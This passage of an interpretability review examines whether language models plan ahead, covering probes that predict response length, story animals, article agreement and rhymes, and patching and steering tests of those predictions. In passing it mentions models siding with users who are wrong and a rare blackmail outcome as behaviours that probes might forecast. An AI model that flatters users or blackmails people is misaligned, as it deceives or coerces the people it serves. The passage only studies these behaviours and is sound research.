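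Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, of six behaviours in four reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The behaviours included refusing a request and siding with a user who was in the wrong. After every sentence, they sampled ten rollouts and used the share showing the behaviour as the label. On prompts held out of training, linear probes identified the more likely outcome in 64–91% of cases, depending on the model and behaviour. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour was already in the text, were much worse at predicting it from earlier sentences.

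The only baselines were random guesses and the average label, so these results don't show how much a reader of the text could have predicted. The labels are also noisy, because each comes from ten rollouts. Where the true probability is 50%, even a perfect probe would differ from the label by about 12 points on average. In one example, the model complied with a request in 70% of rollouts after one opening sentence and 40% after another that differed mainly in its first word, "Okay" or "Alright". With ten rollouts each, the standard error of that difference is about 21 points, so the 30-point gap could be chance.

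A probe that predicts the distribution of sampled continuations does not show how that information got into the activations. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists three possible explanations when a probe finds valid alternatives: the model stores general relations in the environment, the model has worked out the consequences of each alternative, or the probe has learned to reconstruct the alternatives itself. Of these, only working out the consequences resembles planning.

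### What the samples leave out

The frequencies describe what the model would write, not which options it represented and rejected. Sampling from the Blocksworld model that Emami and colleagues trained on optimal plans would have missed legal actions that a probe could still recognise. Sampling can also produce outcomes that the activations at the prefix need not encode. Anna may decline in 30 stories because of a word that the software picks at random three sentences later. Testing whether the activations encode the branches not taken requires examining the activations themselves.

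Sampling can easily miss a rare outcome, which matters if that outcome is blackmail. An outcome with a 1% probability has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 rollouts, and one with a 5% probability has a 60% chance of never appearing in ten. The 5% threshold in the forking-paths method also excludes unlikely tokens at the branching point, even if they would greatly change what follows. An investigator can insert such a token, sample from there and weight the results by the token's probability, but must first know which token to try.

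The sampling temperature also changes the frequencies. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. If Anna's choice depended on a single token, with probabilities of 70% for accepting and 30% for declining at temperature 1, she would decline about 20% of the time at temperature 0.6. Bogdan and colleagues sampled at 0.6, Macar and colleagues at 0.7, and Kortukov and colleagues at 1, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Many studies also exclude the least likely tokens, which can keep a rare option from ever appearing, no matter how many rollouts they sample.

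Farquhar and colleagues found that their method was not particularly sensitive to sampling settings such as temperature, but it only has to rank answers by uncertainty. A probe has to predict the exact probability of each group of continuations, which changes with temperature. The same activations can therefore have different labels, because temperature is applied only after the network has finished computing and doesn't affect the activations at a given prefix.

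## Labels taken from the model's own later text

A cheaper source of labels than repeated sampling is a single finished response. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, give the recipe in its most general form:

1. Give the model a prompt x and store the activations at its last token, before the model has written anything.
2. Let the model write its whole response y.
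3. Apply an attribute function g to the response. The result, g(y), is the label.
4. Repeat this for many prompts, and train a probe to predict g(y) from the stored activations.

In one of their tasks, the model receives the first sentence of a children's story and has to add a sentence that introduces a new animal. After an opening about a car named Dependable, one model wrote that a "chatty parrot" appeared as the car cruised down the highway. Here g returns "parrot", which becomes the label for activations the model computed ten words earlier.

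The Sokoban labels also came from the network's own later behaviour, but a finished game gives a label for every square of the board at every step, and the five classes cover everything that can happen on a square. With a finished story, the investigator gets one label for each attribute they thought of, and also has to decide what g should return for a sentence that contains two animals or none.

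### The token a fixed distance ahead

The simplest attribute function returns the token at a fixed position. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested it on GPT-J-6B. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The activation at "in" has to produce "New", and the test is whether it also encodes "York".

Future Lens tested linear probes on a single activation. It also moved the activation into an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", to see whether the model would then write the original text's continuation (for example, "New York City"). The best method replaced the unrelated prompt with ten trained vectors that helped the model's later layers decode the continuation from the activation. It predicted the token after next with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a table that guesses each token from the one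 before it.

Parts of the design made the task easier. Pal and colleagues used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable passages. Their best method also received the tokens in between, so it had the word "New" when it predicted "York". Completing a familiar name like this is very different from planning a paragraph. The method's accuracy was 95% where GPT-J was at least 90% confident of the next token, and 26% where GPT-J was less than 30% confident.

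In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict tokens up to eight positions ahead in a model's written reasoning. The model had 7 billion parameters, and they had trained it on the test tasks. They counted a prediction as correct if the true token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy was above 50% for the next two tokens and then declined. It held up at longer distances only in tasks where the reasoning follows a rigid pattern, such as counting digits one by one.

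Distance in tokens is also a poor way to describe a plan. If the model writes "a very chatty parrot" instead of "a chatty parrot", the word "parrot" appears one position later and the fixed-distance label changes, although the story is the same.

### Six attributes of a whole response

Dong and colleagues chose attributes that don't depend on an exact position.

| Group | Attribute | What g returns |
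|---|---|---|
| Structure | Response length | Number of tokens |
| Structure | Reasoning steps | Number of steps marked "Step 1:" and so on |
| Content | Story character | Which of four common animals appears |
| Content | Multiple-choice answer | The option chosen after a short explanation |
| Behaviour | Answer confidence | Whether the chosen answer is correct |
| Behaviour | Factual consistency | Whether the model's view of a statement matches the truth |

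The last two need an answer key as well as the response. They are also doubtful examples of plans, since a model that gets a medical question wrong did not plan to do so. A probe for "answer confidence" predicts whether the model will be right, which it could do by recognising hard questions.

The study covered Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Each probe had one hidden layer of 1 to 1,024 units. Dong and colleagues searched over hidden sizes and model layers, and reported the test score of the best combination, averaged over three training runs. Small probes were enough, since scores levelled off at about 16 hidden units for structure, 32 for content and 8 for behaviour.

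Predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones for instruction-trained models and more weakly for base models. On the four classification tasks, probes on both kinds of model did better than random guessing. Within each model family, probe scores for structure and content improved with model size, up to 72 billion parameters.

Dong and colleagues then trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on another. For example, they tested a probe for reasoning steps on competition mathematics after training it on school mathematics, and they tested the animal probe on a different collection of short stories. Scores fell but stayed above the baselines, so the probes had not just learned the quirks of one dataset. They could still have used cues that both datasets share. A complicated question needs more steps in any mathematics collection, and a story set by a pond is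 likely to include a duck or a frog.

#### The dip in the middle

Dong and colleagues also applied the trained probes at evenly spaced points during the response in the animal and answer-confidence tasks. In the animal task, these points ran from the first token to the one just before the animal. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overview, then concentrates on local wording, and finally has enough context to make the outcome clear.

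The dip may be an artifact of the probes' training data. Dong and colleagues enlarged their datasets with responses cut off several tokens before the animal or the answer, so the probes may have had many examples from the start of a response and from just before the key word, but few from the middle. Training a separate probe at each position would show whether the dip remains.

The same step makes the main scores harder to interpret. If the test sets included shortened responses, the probes' success came partly from text the model had already written, not from the prompt alone.

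### Swapping the activations behind the animal

Dong and colleagues count any clearly better-than-chance prediction as evidence of planning and leave the question of causation to later work. Hanna and Ameisen, whose definition of planning requires causation, repeated the animal task to test for it.

They gave the first sentences of 1,000 stories to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the models in the original study, and to models from the Qwen3 family. For each model, they kept the responses that contained one of its four most common animals, usually at least 600, and trained probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3, the probes reached F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer except the first. Scores were close to 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and below 0.5 for the other Qwen3 models. Random guessing among four animals would score about 0.25, so the original finding replicated,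 at least for some models.

For the causal test, they paired prompts that had led to different animals. Suppose prompt A had led to a fox and prompt B to a rabbit. They ran prompt A but replaced the activations at its last token, in every layer, with those from prompt B. Any probe reading that position would then give the same output as for prompt B. The next token would also be the same as for prompt B, and later tokens that attended to that position would receive prompt B's values. If the information that the probe reads determines the animal, the model should write about a rabbit.

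The patch changed the animal to match prompt B in fewer than 10% of cases for every model tested. It changed the animal at all in fewer than 30%. Some of the matches may be due to chance. If the patch merely disrupted the story and the model then picked at random from the other three common animals, a third of the changes would match prompt B.

The probe and the model may instead both depend on the opening sentence. Suppose the sentence mentions a forest, which makes a fox more likely. The activation at the end of the prompt carries some information about the forest, and a probe can use it to predict "fox". When the model later reaches the noun, it can attend directly to the word "forest" and produce "fox" without having chosen the animal in advance. Patching the activation at the last prompt token doesn't remove the word "forest" from the context, so the model can still attend to it.

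Hanna and Ameisen caution that the patch had more effect on Llama-3, the only model they tested from the original study, than on the Qwen3 models. They also caution that the model might store its choice at several positions, in which case replacing one of them would not be enough. A better test would have to find the part of the activations that encodes the animal and change only that part, wherever it occurs, because patching the whole prompt would amount to running prompt B.

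#### Words that prepare for no particular animal

They also looked at the words before the animal. In one continuation, Mia and her father are polishing their car when "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". A mouse, a kitten or a rabbit could also be small and curious. The article doesn't help identify the animal either, because "a" agrees with "small" and would stay the same if the animal were an owl. An article has to agree with the noun only when it comes directly before it, as in "an accountant".

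Nothing before "fox" therefore suggests that the model was preparing for a fox, and backward planning requires such evidence. Hanna and Ameisen consider planning unlikely in this task. The patching result is stronger evidence against an early choice than the wording is, since a writer who had decided on a fox from the start might have produced the same sentence.

### How long the response will be

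Length is a convenient attribute to predict because every finished text has one and a program can measure it exactly. Companies that run language models can also schedule requests better if they know how long the answers will be. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) reuses the model's own activations to predict length, instead of using a separate predictor.

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained two kinds of linear probe on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One reads the last token of the prompt and predicts the total length of the response. The other reads each token of the response and predicts how many tokens remain. The table gives their average errors, in tokens, for Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems.

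| Predictor | Total length, from the prompt | Remaining length, at every token |
|---|---|---|
| Always the median | 58.7 | 70.2 |
| Wording and length of the prompt | 50.5 | – |
| Prompt probe's prediction, minus one per token | – | 44.0 |
| Linear probe | 42.3 | 36.6 |

A simple predictor given only the prompt's text achieves about half of the prompt probe's improvement over the median. The other half may come from information that is harder to extract from the text, or from something internal to the model.

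No predictor can get response length exactly right, because the model samples its tokens and so gives responses of different lengths to the same prompt. To estimate the unavoidable error, Merzouk and colleagues drew ten responses to each prompt and predicted the length of each from the median of the other nine. The average error was 34.8 tokens. The probe's error of 42.3 tokens is only 7.5 tokens above that estimate.

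The second probe's estimate can also rise. In solutions by Qwen3-4B, it jumped by 73 tokens on average at the word "Wait", which often marks the discovery of a mistake. At comparable tokens, it fell by 0.7. The jump may reflect a change in the model's internal representation of how much work remains, but the probe may only be responding to the word "Wait", which tends to come before a lot of text. The analysis can't separate these explanations.

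Adding the probe's direction to Llama's layer 24 activations changed the average response length from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283, depending on the strength of the steering. Merzouk and colleagues chose the layer and the range of strengths after seeing the results, and did not compare the direction with random ones. They avoid the word "plan" because they have not shown that the model uses the estimate when it is not being steered.

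#### Length or difficulty

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, report what they call planning in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before they answer. Linear probes on the activation just before the reasoning began predicted its length on competition mathematics problems with correlations above 0.8.

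They then subtracted the average activation for the easiest problems from the averages for harder ones. Adding the resulting vector made the reasoning longer, and subtracting it made the reasoning shorter, while the final answer stayed about the same length. Accuracy usually fell when the reasoning got shorter.

This is causal evidence, but it may concern difficulty rather than length. The problems come in five levels of difficulty, and harder ones take longer to solve, so a probe that detects difficulty can also predict length. Sheng and colleagues built their steering vector from the difficulty levels, so it may have made the model treat a problem as harder and therefore reason for longer. A model could also predict the length of a solution without having planned its content.

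Xu and colleagues found that the length of the reasoning was hard to predict on most of their 12 tasks. It was predictable when the model had to count how often a digit occurred, because the reasoning goes through the input item by item, so a longer input means longer reasoning. It was much less predictable when the model had to decide whether two points in a network were connected, because the length then depends on a path that the model has yet to find.

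They also probed for the final answer. In the counting task, the model must say whether the digit occurs an even or an odd number of times. When one digit was left to count, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, no better than chance. After the last digit, this rose to 0.97. On easier tasks, such as common-sense questions, the probe could partly predict the answer within the first five tokens of reasoning. But on almost all tasks these early predictions were less accurate than the answers Qwen3-32B gave when it had to respond without reasoning, so they look more like a first impression than the result of planning.

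### Predictability that grows with the text

A probe's accuracy can also rise steadily as the model writes. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked two models to write lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. At each comma, they used a linear regression to predict the number eight tokens ahead, three numbers later. R² rose over the course of the list to nearly 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and close to 1 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

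Their explanation is that a prompt written by a person differs from text the model would write itself, which leaves the model uncertain how to continue. As the model's own text accumulates, they say, the uncertainty shrinks and its plan settles. Unlike Dong and colleagues, they fitted a new regression at each position, so the pattern can't come from applying one probe at positions it wasn't trained on.

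The evidence is weak for other reasons. Each regression had 69 lists to learn from and about 4,000 values per activation, and Yan and colleagues describe no test on held-out lists, so a good fit could be partly chance. The models also always chose the most probable token, and lists written this way can fall into a repeating pattern. Later numbers in the list are then easy to predict from earlier ones without a plan. Yan and colleagues also say that free text may behave differently.

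### Choosing the attribute

The prompt already fixes some attributes of the later text. When Merzouk and colleagues had Llama count down from a given number, the prompt probe's error was 5 tokens, compared with 150 for predicting the median. The probe only has to read the number in the prompt. Probes trained on such counting tasks did not beat the median prediction on ordinary questions in any of 22 tests, so they had probably not learned a general signal for length.

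A similar doubt applies to *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to follow instructions about length. It found that the length of a response could be decoded from its first token, starting at around layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, and that training made the length more decodable. The paper interprets this as planning, but if the prompt asks for 100 words, a probe can decode the requested length, which will predict the real length better once the model has learned to follow such requests.

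It matters how easily the label can be worked out from the prompt, not just whether the prompt determines it. In the digit-counting task, the input determines the answer completely, yet the probe could not recover the answer until the model had finished counting.

Other attributes show up in the first token. If a response is about to begin with "No", a probe for disagreement only has to predict the next word. Dong and colleagues therefore excluded stories with an animal in the first two words, and answers that came at the start of a sentence. An opening can also narrow the choice without naming an animal. "High in the oak tree", for example, makes a squirrel or an owl much more likely than a fox. Comparing stories that open with the same words would remove this clue.

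#### Which responses to keep

Uneven classes create a different problem. A probe can be accurate by always giving the most common answer, as it could in Sokoban by always answering NEVER. Dong and colleagues kept the four most common animals and balanced the classes. This makes the score easier to interpret, but it requires looking at the finished responses to choose the test cases. Someone monitoring a model before it writes can't know that the story will contain exactly one of four animals.

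Leaving out unfinished responses has the same drawback. Merzouk and colleagues excluded every response that reached their limit of 1,024 tokens. For Llama on a dataset of long reasoning problems, this removed the longest 31% of the test responses.

The labels also depend on whether the text is generated greedily or sampled. Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, so each prompt has exactly one label. In ordinary use, models usually sample. Like the label from a single rollout, the greedy label doesn't show how likely the other animals were. Dong and colleagues suggest averaging the attribute over about ten samples, or training on the whole distribution. An average makes sense for length, which is a number, but not for animals, which are categories.

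#### Plans that change

Labels from later text are also correct only if the model carries out its plan. Suppose the activations at the end of the prompt encode a plan to write about a fox, but random sampling then picks the word "feathered" and the model continues with an owl. The label is "owl", so a probe that correctly reads "fox" is counted as wrong.

Merzouk and colleagues give an example in which this may have happened. Partway through a long solution, the probe estimated that 71 tokens remained. At the next token, "Wait", the estimate rose to 277, and the true number was about 800. Measured against the label, 71 was a very bad estimate. But if the model had been about to finish and then turned back to correct a mistake, 71 may have been a good estimate of how much it had been on course to write. Sampling continuations from just before "Wait" would help to settle this by showing how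 often the model finishes soon after that point.

A probe trained on plans that were mostly carried out can sometimes reveal an abandoned plan. In Sokoban, the abandoned first route was recognisable as a plan because its squares formed a connected path towards a target. If a probe predicts "fox" in a story that turns out to be about an owl, the word has no such structure, and the prediction may just be an error.

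### Outlines and written reasoning

A model's written plan can also supply labels. Suppose the model outlines an essay about cycling to work, with sections on health, cost and safety, and then writes the essay. The outline lists the topics in order, so the investigator doesn't have to invent an attribute function for them.

If the model writes an outline before the essay, the outline becomes part of the prefix, and a probe that predicts "safety" during the section on cost may only be recovering that topic from the outline. The investigator could take activations from before the outline, but then the outline is just more later text to predict. The model could also write the outline in one run and the essay in another. The label is then right only if the model would have followed the same outline both times, and the investigator has to read the finished essay to check this.

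A model's statements about its future text can also be inaccurate. Dong and colleagues asked their models to estimate the length of an answer before giving it, and compared the estimates with the lengths of answers from a separate run. The base models' estimates were almost unrelated to those lengths. Most instruction-trained models did only slightly better, and still far worse than the probes. These were small models from 2023 and 2024. People are also poor at guessing how many tokens they will write, so the models might have done better at predicting topics than lengths.

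Written reasoning is useful here because each idea appears at a definite point. If a model writes "I should convert this to decimal first", an investigator can use that sentence to label the activations from several sentences earlier and test whether the idea was already there. But the tic-tac-toe models wrote false statements about the board, so it is safer to treat such a label as a record of what the model later wrote than of what its activations contained.

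## Tasks in which a later word constrains earlier ones

A story can introduce a fox without any preparation, so the words before "fox" are poor evidence for or against a plan. Rhyme and grammatical agreement do require preparation. The second line of a couplet has to end in a word that rhymes with the first line and makes sense, and a writer who doesn't think about the rhyme until the last word may find that nothing fits. Agreement imposes a similar constraint over a shorter distance, as when the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows.

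These tasks have some of the advantages of a board game. Investigators know in advance where the target word will appear and what type of word it will be. A program can check the result, usually with the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, which lists the pronunciations of English words. Investigators can also change the rhyme and little else by replacing "fright" with "fear" at the end of the first line. However, several rhyming words may fit, so there is still no single correct answer.

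### Agreement with the next word

Hanna and Ameisen built three agreement tasks for Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In each task, the model has to write a short word whose form depends on the word after it.

| Task | End of the prompt | Next word | Word it must agree with | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 458 |
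| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 |
| el/la (Spanish) | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo (octopus) | 411 |

Of the 458 English nouns, 105 need "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time without looking ahead. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Among the larger models, the share of "an" cases they got right rose with size, passing 80% at 14 billion parameters.

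The small models failed the is/are task because they did not use the number to choose the verb, even though they could work the number out. When the researchers supplied the verb, these models wrote the correct number whether or not the verb agreed with it, which produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". The 14-billion-parameter model was more sensitive to agreement and tended to write "1" when it was wrongly given "is".

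To test for causation, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features at the prompt's last word, "is", that represent the coming noun, such as a feature for "accountant" in the table's example. Setting these features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had got it wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. When the right article was "a", these changes had little effect, so "a" seems to be a default that the noun sometimes overrides.

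Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the noun features promote "an" directly, as they might if "an accountant" worked like one long word. When they boosted the noun features while holding all other features fixed, the effect became much weaker, so most of it passes through later features, including some that promote "a" or "an". The is/are result is also hard to explain as one long word, because "is 1 dog" is not a stock phrase.

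The results were weaker in Spanish. No model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and the interventions had little effect, mainly because few features for the noun were active. Chinese has measure words, which work like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread" and depend on the noun that follows. On ten Chinese sentences, replacing one sentence's noun features with another's produced the other sentence's measure word in about 20% of cases for the smallest model and 52% for the largest.

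Maar and colleagues tested agreement between article and noun in 23 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote questions that hint at one noun of a pair, such as "elephant" and "whale", and at the end of the question they steered the model towards the other noun. In all 23 models, steering towards "whale" made "an" less common and "a" more common, although the model had not yet written the noun.

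The researchers also tried a version of the is/are task on Gemma 3 27B. In one example, the prompt said that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, so the answer should be "are 3". Steering made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers put "is" into the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering vector had changed the number as well as the verb. But this example was favourable. Averaged over the test questions, steering produced the target number in at most 9% of cases.

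### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

Agreement tests planning over a token or two, while a rhyming couplet tests it over a whole line. In the best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, follows the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the much smaller Gemma-2-2B improvises its rhyme. The paper describes two ways to write such a line. An improviser writes word by word and looks for a rhyme for "grab it" only when the line needs its last word. A planner picks "rabbit" first and then chooses words that lead up to it. Both can produce the same line, so we can't tell from the text alone which one wrote it.

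Changing the activations can distinguish planning from improvisation. Suppose an investigator removes "rabbit" from the activations before the second line begins. A model that improvises should write the same opening words as before, because it had not yet chosen an ending. A model that plans should pick another rhyme, such as "habit", and write a different line, because "like a starving" doesn't lead to "habit".

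In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the newline, the token that ends the first line, they found active features for both "rabbit" and "habit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to write "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also found that the same "rabbit" features had promoted the word "like" in the original line, acting through features for comparisons. This is backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense.

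They then intervened at one token at a time, suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" taken from another poem. The last word changed only when they did this at the newline.

In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In some of the new lines, earlier words lead up to the ending. After a first line about moonlight, the "green" injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where "meadow" and "verdant" both point to the last word. But a poem about a bot named Claude continued with "who tried to be helpful and green", a line that almost any adjective could have ended. They did not report how many of the successful lines were of each kind, so the 70% figure measures how often the injection controlled the ending, not how often the model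 planned backward from it.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. Either the dictionary of 30 million features lacked the right ones for the other half, or the model does not always plan. The paper also presents its case studies as successes chosen from a larger number of attempts. The carrot couplet therefore shows that this model can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does.

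### Steering the rhyme in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on it. Maar and colleagues designed a simpler one that works on any open model and needs no dictionary of features. They chose ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "night", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. To steer from "-ing" towards "-ight", for example, one would compute

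v = 1.5 × (average activation for "-ight" lines − average activation for "-ing" lines)

from 85 lines per family, with both averages taken at the same layer and position. The vector v is then added at that one token while the model completes a line it has not seen before. Maar and colleagues sampled 50 completions for each of 20 test lines per family.

Given a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. In most of them, steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended in the original one. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

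#### Regenerating the last word

A model could respond to the steering vector only at the very end of the line, by swapping "sing" for "light". To find out whether the earlier words had also been written with the rhyme in mind, Maar and colleagues removed everything else that could reveal it:

1. Let the model complete a couplet. After a first line ending in "brick", it might write "And stood for years, enduring every trick".
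2. Delete the first line and the last word, which leaves "And stood for years, enduring every".
3. Have the model write the next word from this fragment alone.
4. Count how often the new word belongs to the original rhyme family, and compare this with the average rate for the other families.

The fragment contains no instruction to rhyme and no word to rhyme with, so if words like "trick" still come up more often than chance, the words in the fragment must have made them more likely. Such words did come up more often than chance in all 23 models. Fragments of steered lines also led to the new rhyme about as often as fragments of unsteered lines led to the original one.

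A shared topic could produce part of this effect. If the first line describes a sunset and ends in "light", a second line on the same subject may well end in "night" even if the model hasn't planned the rhyme. The comparison with steered lines reduces this worry because their first lines belong to a different rhyme family, although an average over "-ight" lines may also encode topics such as darkness and stars. The test also doesn't measure how early the preparation starts. In "day and night", the phrase "day and" is enough to make "night" likely, so a model that started preparing the rhyme only three words before the end would pass.

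#### Couplets in Qwen-3

In a stricter comparison, Hanna and Ameisen had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 write 985 first lines on 43 topics, and smaller Qwen-3 models complete them. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. When they weakened the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is good evidence of forward planning under their definition.

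To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from two versions of the second line, the original and the one written under steering. They kept the steering on and had the model finish each. If the model had written the steered line to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often after the steered line than after the original. It produced the new rhyme about equally often after both.

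With the steering turned off, the models finished the steered lines with a word that rhymed with the original first line nearly 60% of the time. So most of the steered lines could still end in the rhyme that the steering was meant to move them away from.

The models seem to find the rhyme late. Towards the end of the second line, features that respond to an approaching line ending become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, and the model copies the rhyme sound from there. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened these features near the start of the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too early. Preventing five attention heads from attending to the first line made rhymes less frequent.

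In a minority of couplets, the larger models seemed to plan ahead by a short phrase. A feature for "night" was sometimes active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while models continued the openings of children's stories. They counted how often the output contained the feature's word, stayed coherent and led up to the word with a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". Even the 14-billion-parameter model did all three in only about 10% of cases.

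### The rhyme word and the line break

All of these models respond to a change at the last word of the first line, but so would an improviser, because that word sets the rhyme. A person who writes the second line without a plan, and looks back for the rhyme only on reaching the last word, will end the line differently if someone has meanwhile changed "fright" to "fear". Changing the activation at "fright" does much the same thing to a model. The experiment shows that the model uses the cue, but the model may not use it until the last word of the second line.

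A newline has no sound of its own, so if it carries information about the rhyme, the model has put that information there by attending to previous words, before writing the second line. If changing only the representation at the newline also changes the rhyme, later positions must be using the stored information instead of the original cue. This is closer to what people mean by a plan, though the newline might hold just the sound "-ight" and not a particular word.

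Ma and Rui compared the two locations in *Where's the Plan?*, using 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first wrote 1,200 couplets, and each model completed the first lines. Ma and Rui then trained linear probes to predict the last word from the activation at the newline, on average eight tokens earlier. These probes were far more accurate than the ones for ordinary text, which at that distance were no longer clearly better than predictions from token frequencies. The couplet probes therefore detected something specific to rhyming text, not a general ability of models to look eight tokens ahead.

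The newline probes also beat probes on the first word of the second line, and this gap tended to grow with model size. In Gemma-3 it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. But the newline may just encode the sound of the previous word, whether or not the model uses that sound later.

#### Patching each location

For the causal test, Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line. In one pair, the line ends with "a sudden sense of fright" or "a sudden sense of fear". They ran the "fright" prompt with an activation taken from the "fear" prompt and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, the second line became "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows the results of replacing the activations in every layer at one position, with 20 samples per pair.

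| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the other ten models, patching the newline produced the new rhyme in at most 7% of samples. So only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline, although probes could also decode the rhyme there in the largest Qwen and Llama models. A researcher with only the probe results would have concluded that all three models had a stored plan.

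Patching one layer at a time shows at which layer the change takes place. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word works in the early layers because the newline has not yet copied the information. Around layer 30, this stops working and patching the newline starts to work. The effect of patching the newline peaks at layer 33, where 63% of lines take the new rhyme. Ma and Rui call this switch a handoff. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B show no handoff, and later positions keep reading from the last word.

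Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Three of these attend almost entirely from the newline to the last word of the line. They replaced the rhyme word's activation, recorded what the five heads then wrote at the newline, and inserted only that output into a normal run. This produced the new rhyme in 57% of samples, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

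The main weakness of the patching experiment is that it used only five pairs of prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the 63% peak runs from 48% to 78%, and individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. But a steering experiment with ten rhyme sounds and many more lines gave the same pattern in the three largest models, and newline steering in Gemma-3-27B reached 85–95%. Maar and colleagues had independently found that newline steering works in this model. Neither the patching experiment nor this steering experiment measured whether the words in the middle of the line set up the new rhyme.

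When Maar and colleagues prevented Gemma 3 27B from attending to the newline, it could still rhyme by using the last word. When they blocked the last word instead, it could rhyme by using the newline. It failed only when they blocked both. An intervention at one location can therefore understate how much the model depends on information about the rhyme.

#### Smaller models and a misleading score

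Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Haiku result on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering at the newline strongly affected the first word of the next line rather than the rhyme word. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting a feature for "around" made the second line start with that word in 703 of 720 samples. The line usually still didn't end with the injected rhyme. For example, "Around the beach he soon found out" keeps the prompt's original rhyme.

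This was easy to miss because the scoring included lines that just repeated the injected word. Among lines without that word, 20 ended in the same rhyme family as "around" before steering and none did after. When all lines are counted, the number rose from 21 of 720 to 38, which looks like a small success.

Steering depends on having found the right features, so Jacopin also patched the newline activations in Gemma 2 2B between pairs of poems that differed only in the last word before the newline. The patched model rhymed with the other poem's word in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance. The newline activations differed between the two poems, so they contained some information about the preceding word, but the model made little or no use of it for the rhyme.

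### Why the verdicts differ

Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even large models seldom plan far ahead. The two studies required different things of the models.

| Study | Where it intervened | What it required of the words in between |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Newline | That they change to suit the new ending, judged from examples |
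| Maar and colleagues | Last word or newline | That they make the rhyme likelier than chance |
| Hanna and Ameisen | End of the first line | That they suit the new rhyme better than the original line does |
| Ma and Rui | Last word and newline separately | Nothing |

For couplets, the claim that planning is universal rests mainly on steering at the last word. Planning at the newline is an exception in Maar and colleagues' own results, which agree with those of Ma and Rui on Gemma 3 27B. Forward planning is found almost everywhere if any early influence on the rhyme counts, but in very few open models if it requires a stored target away from the cue.

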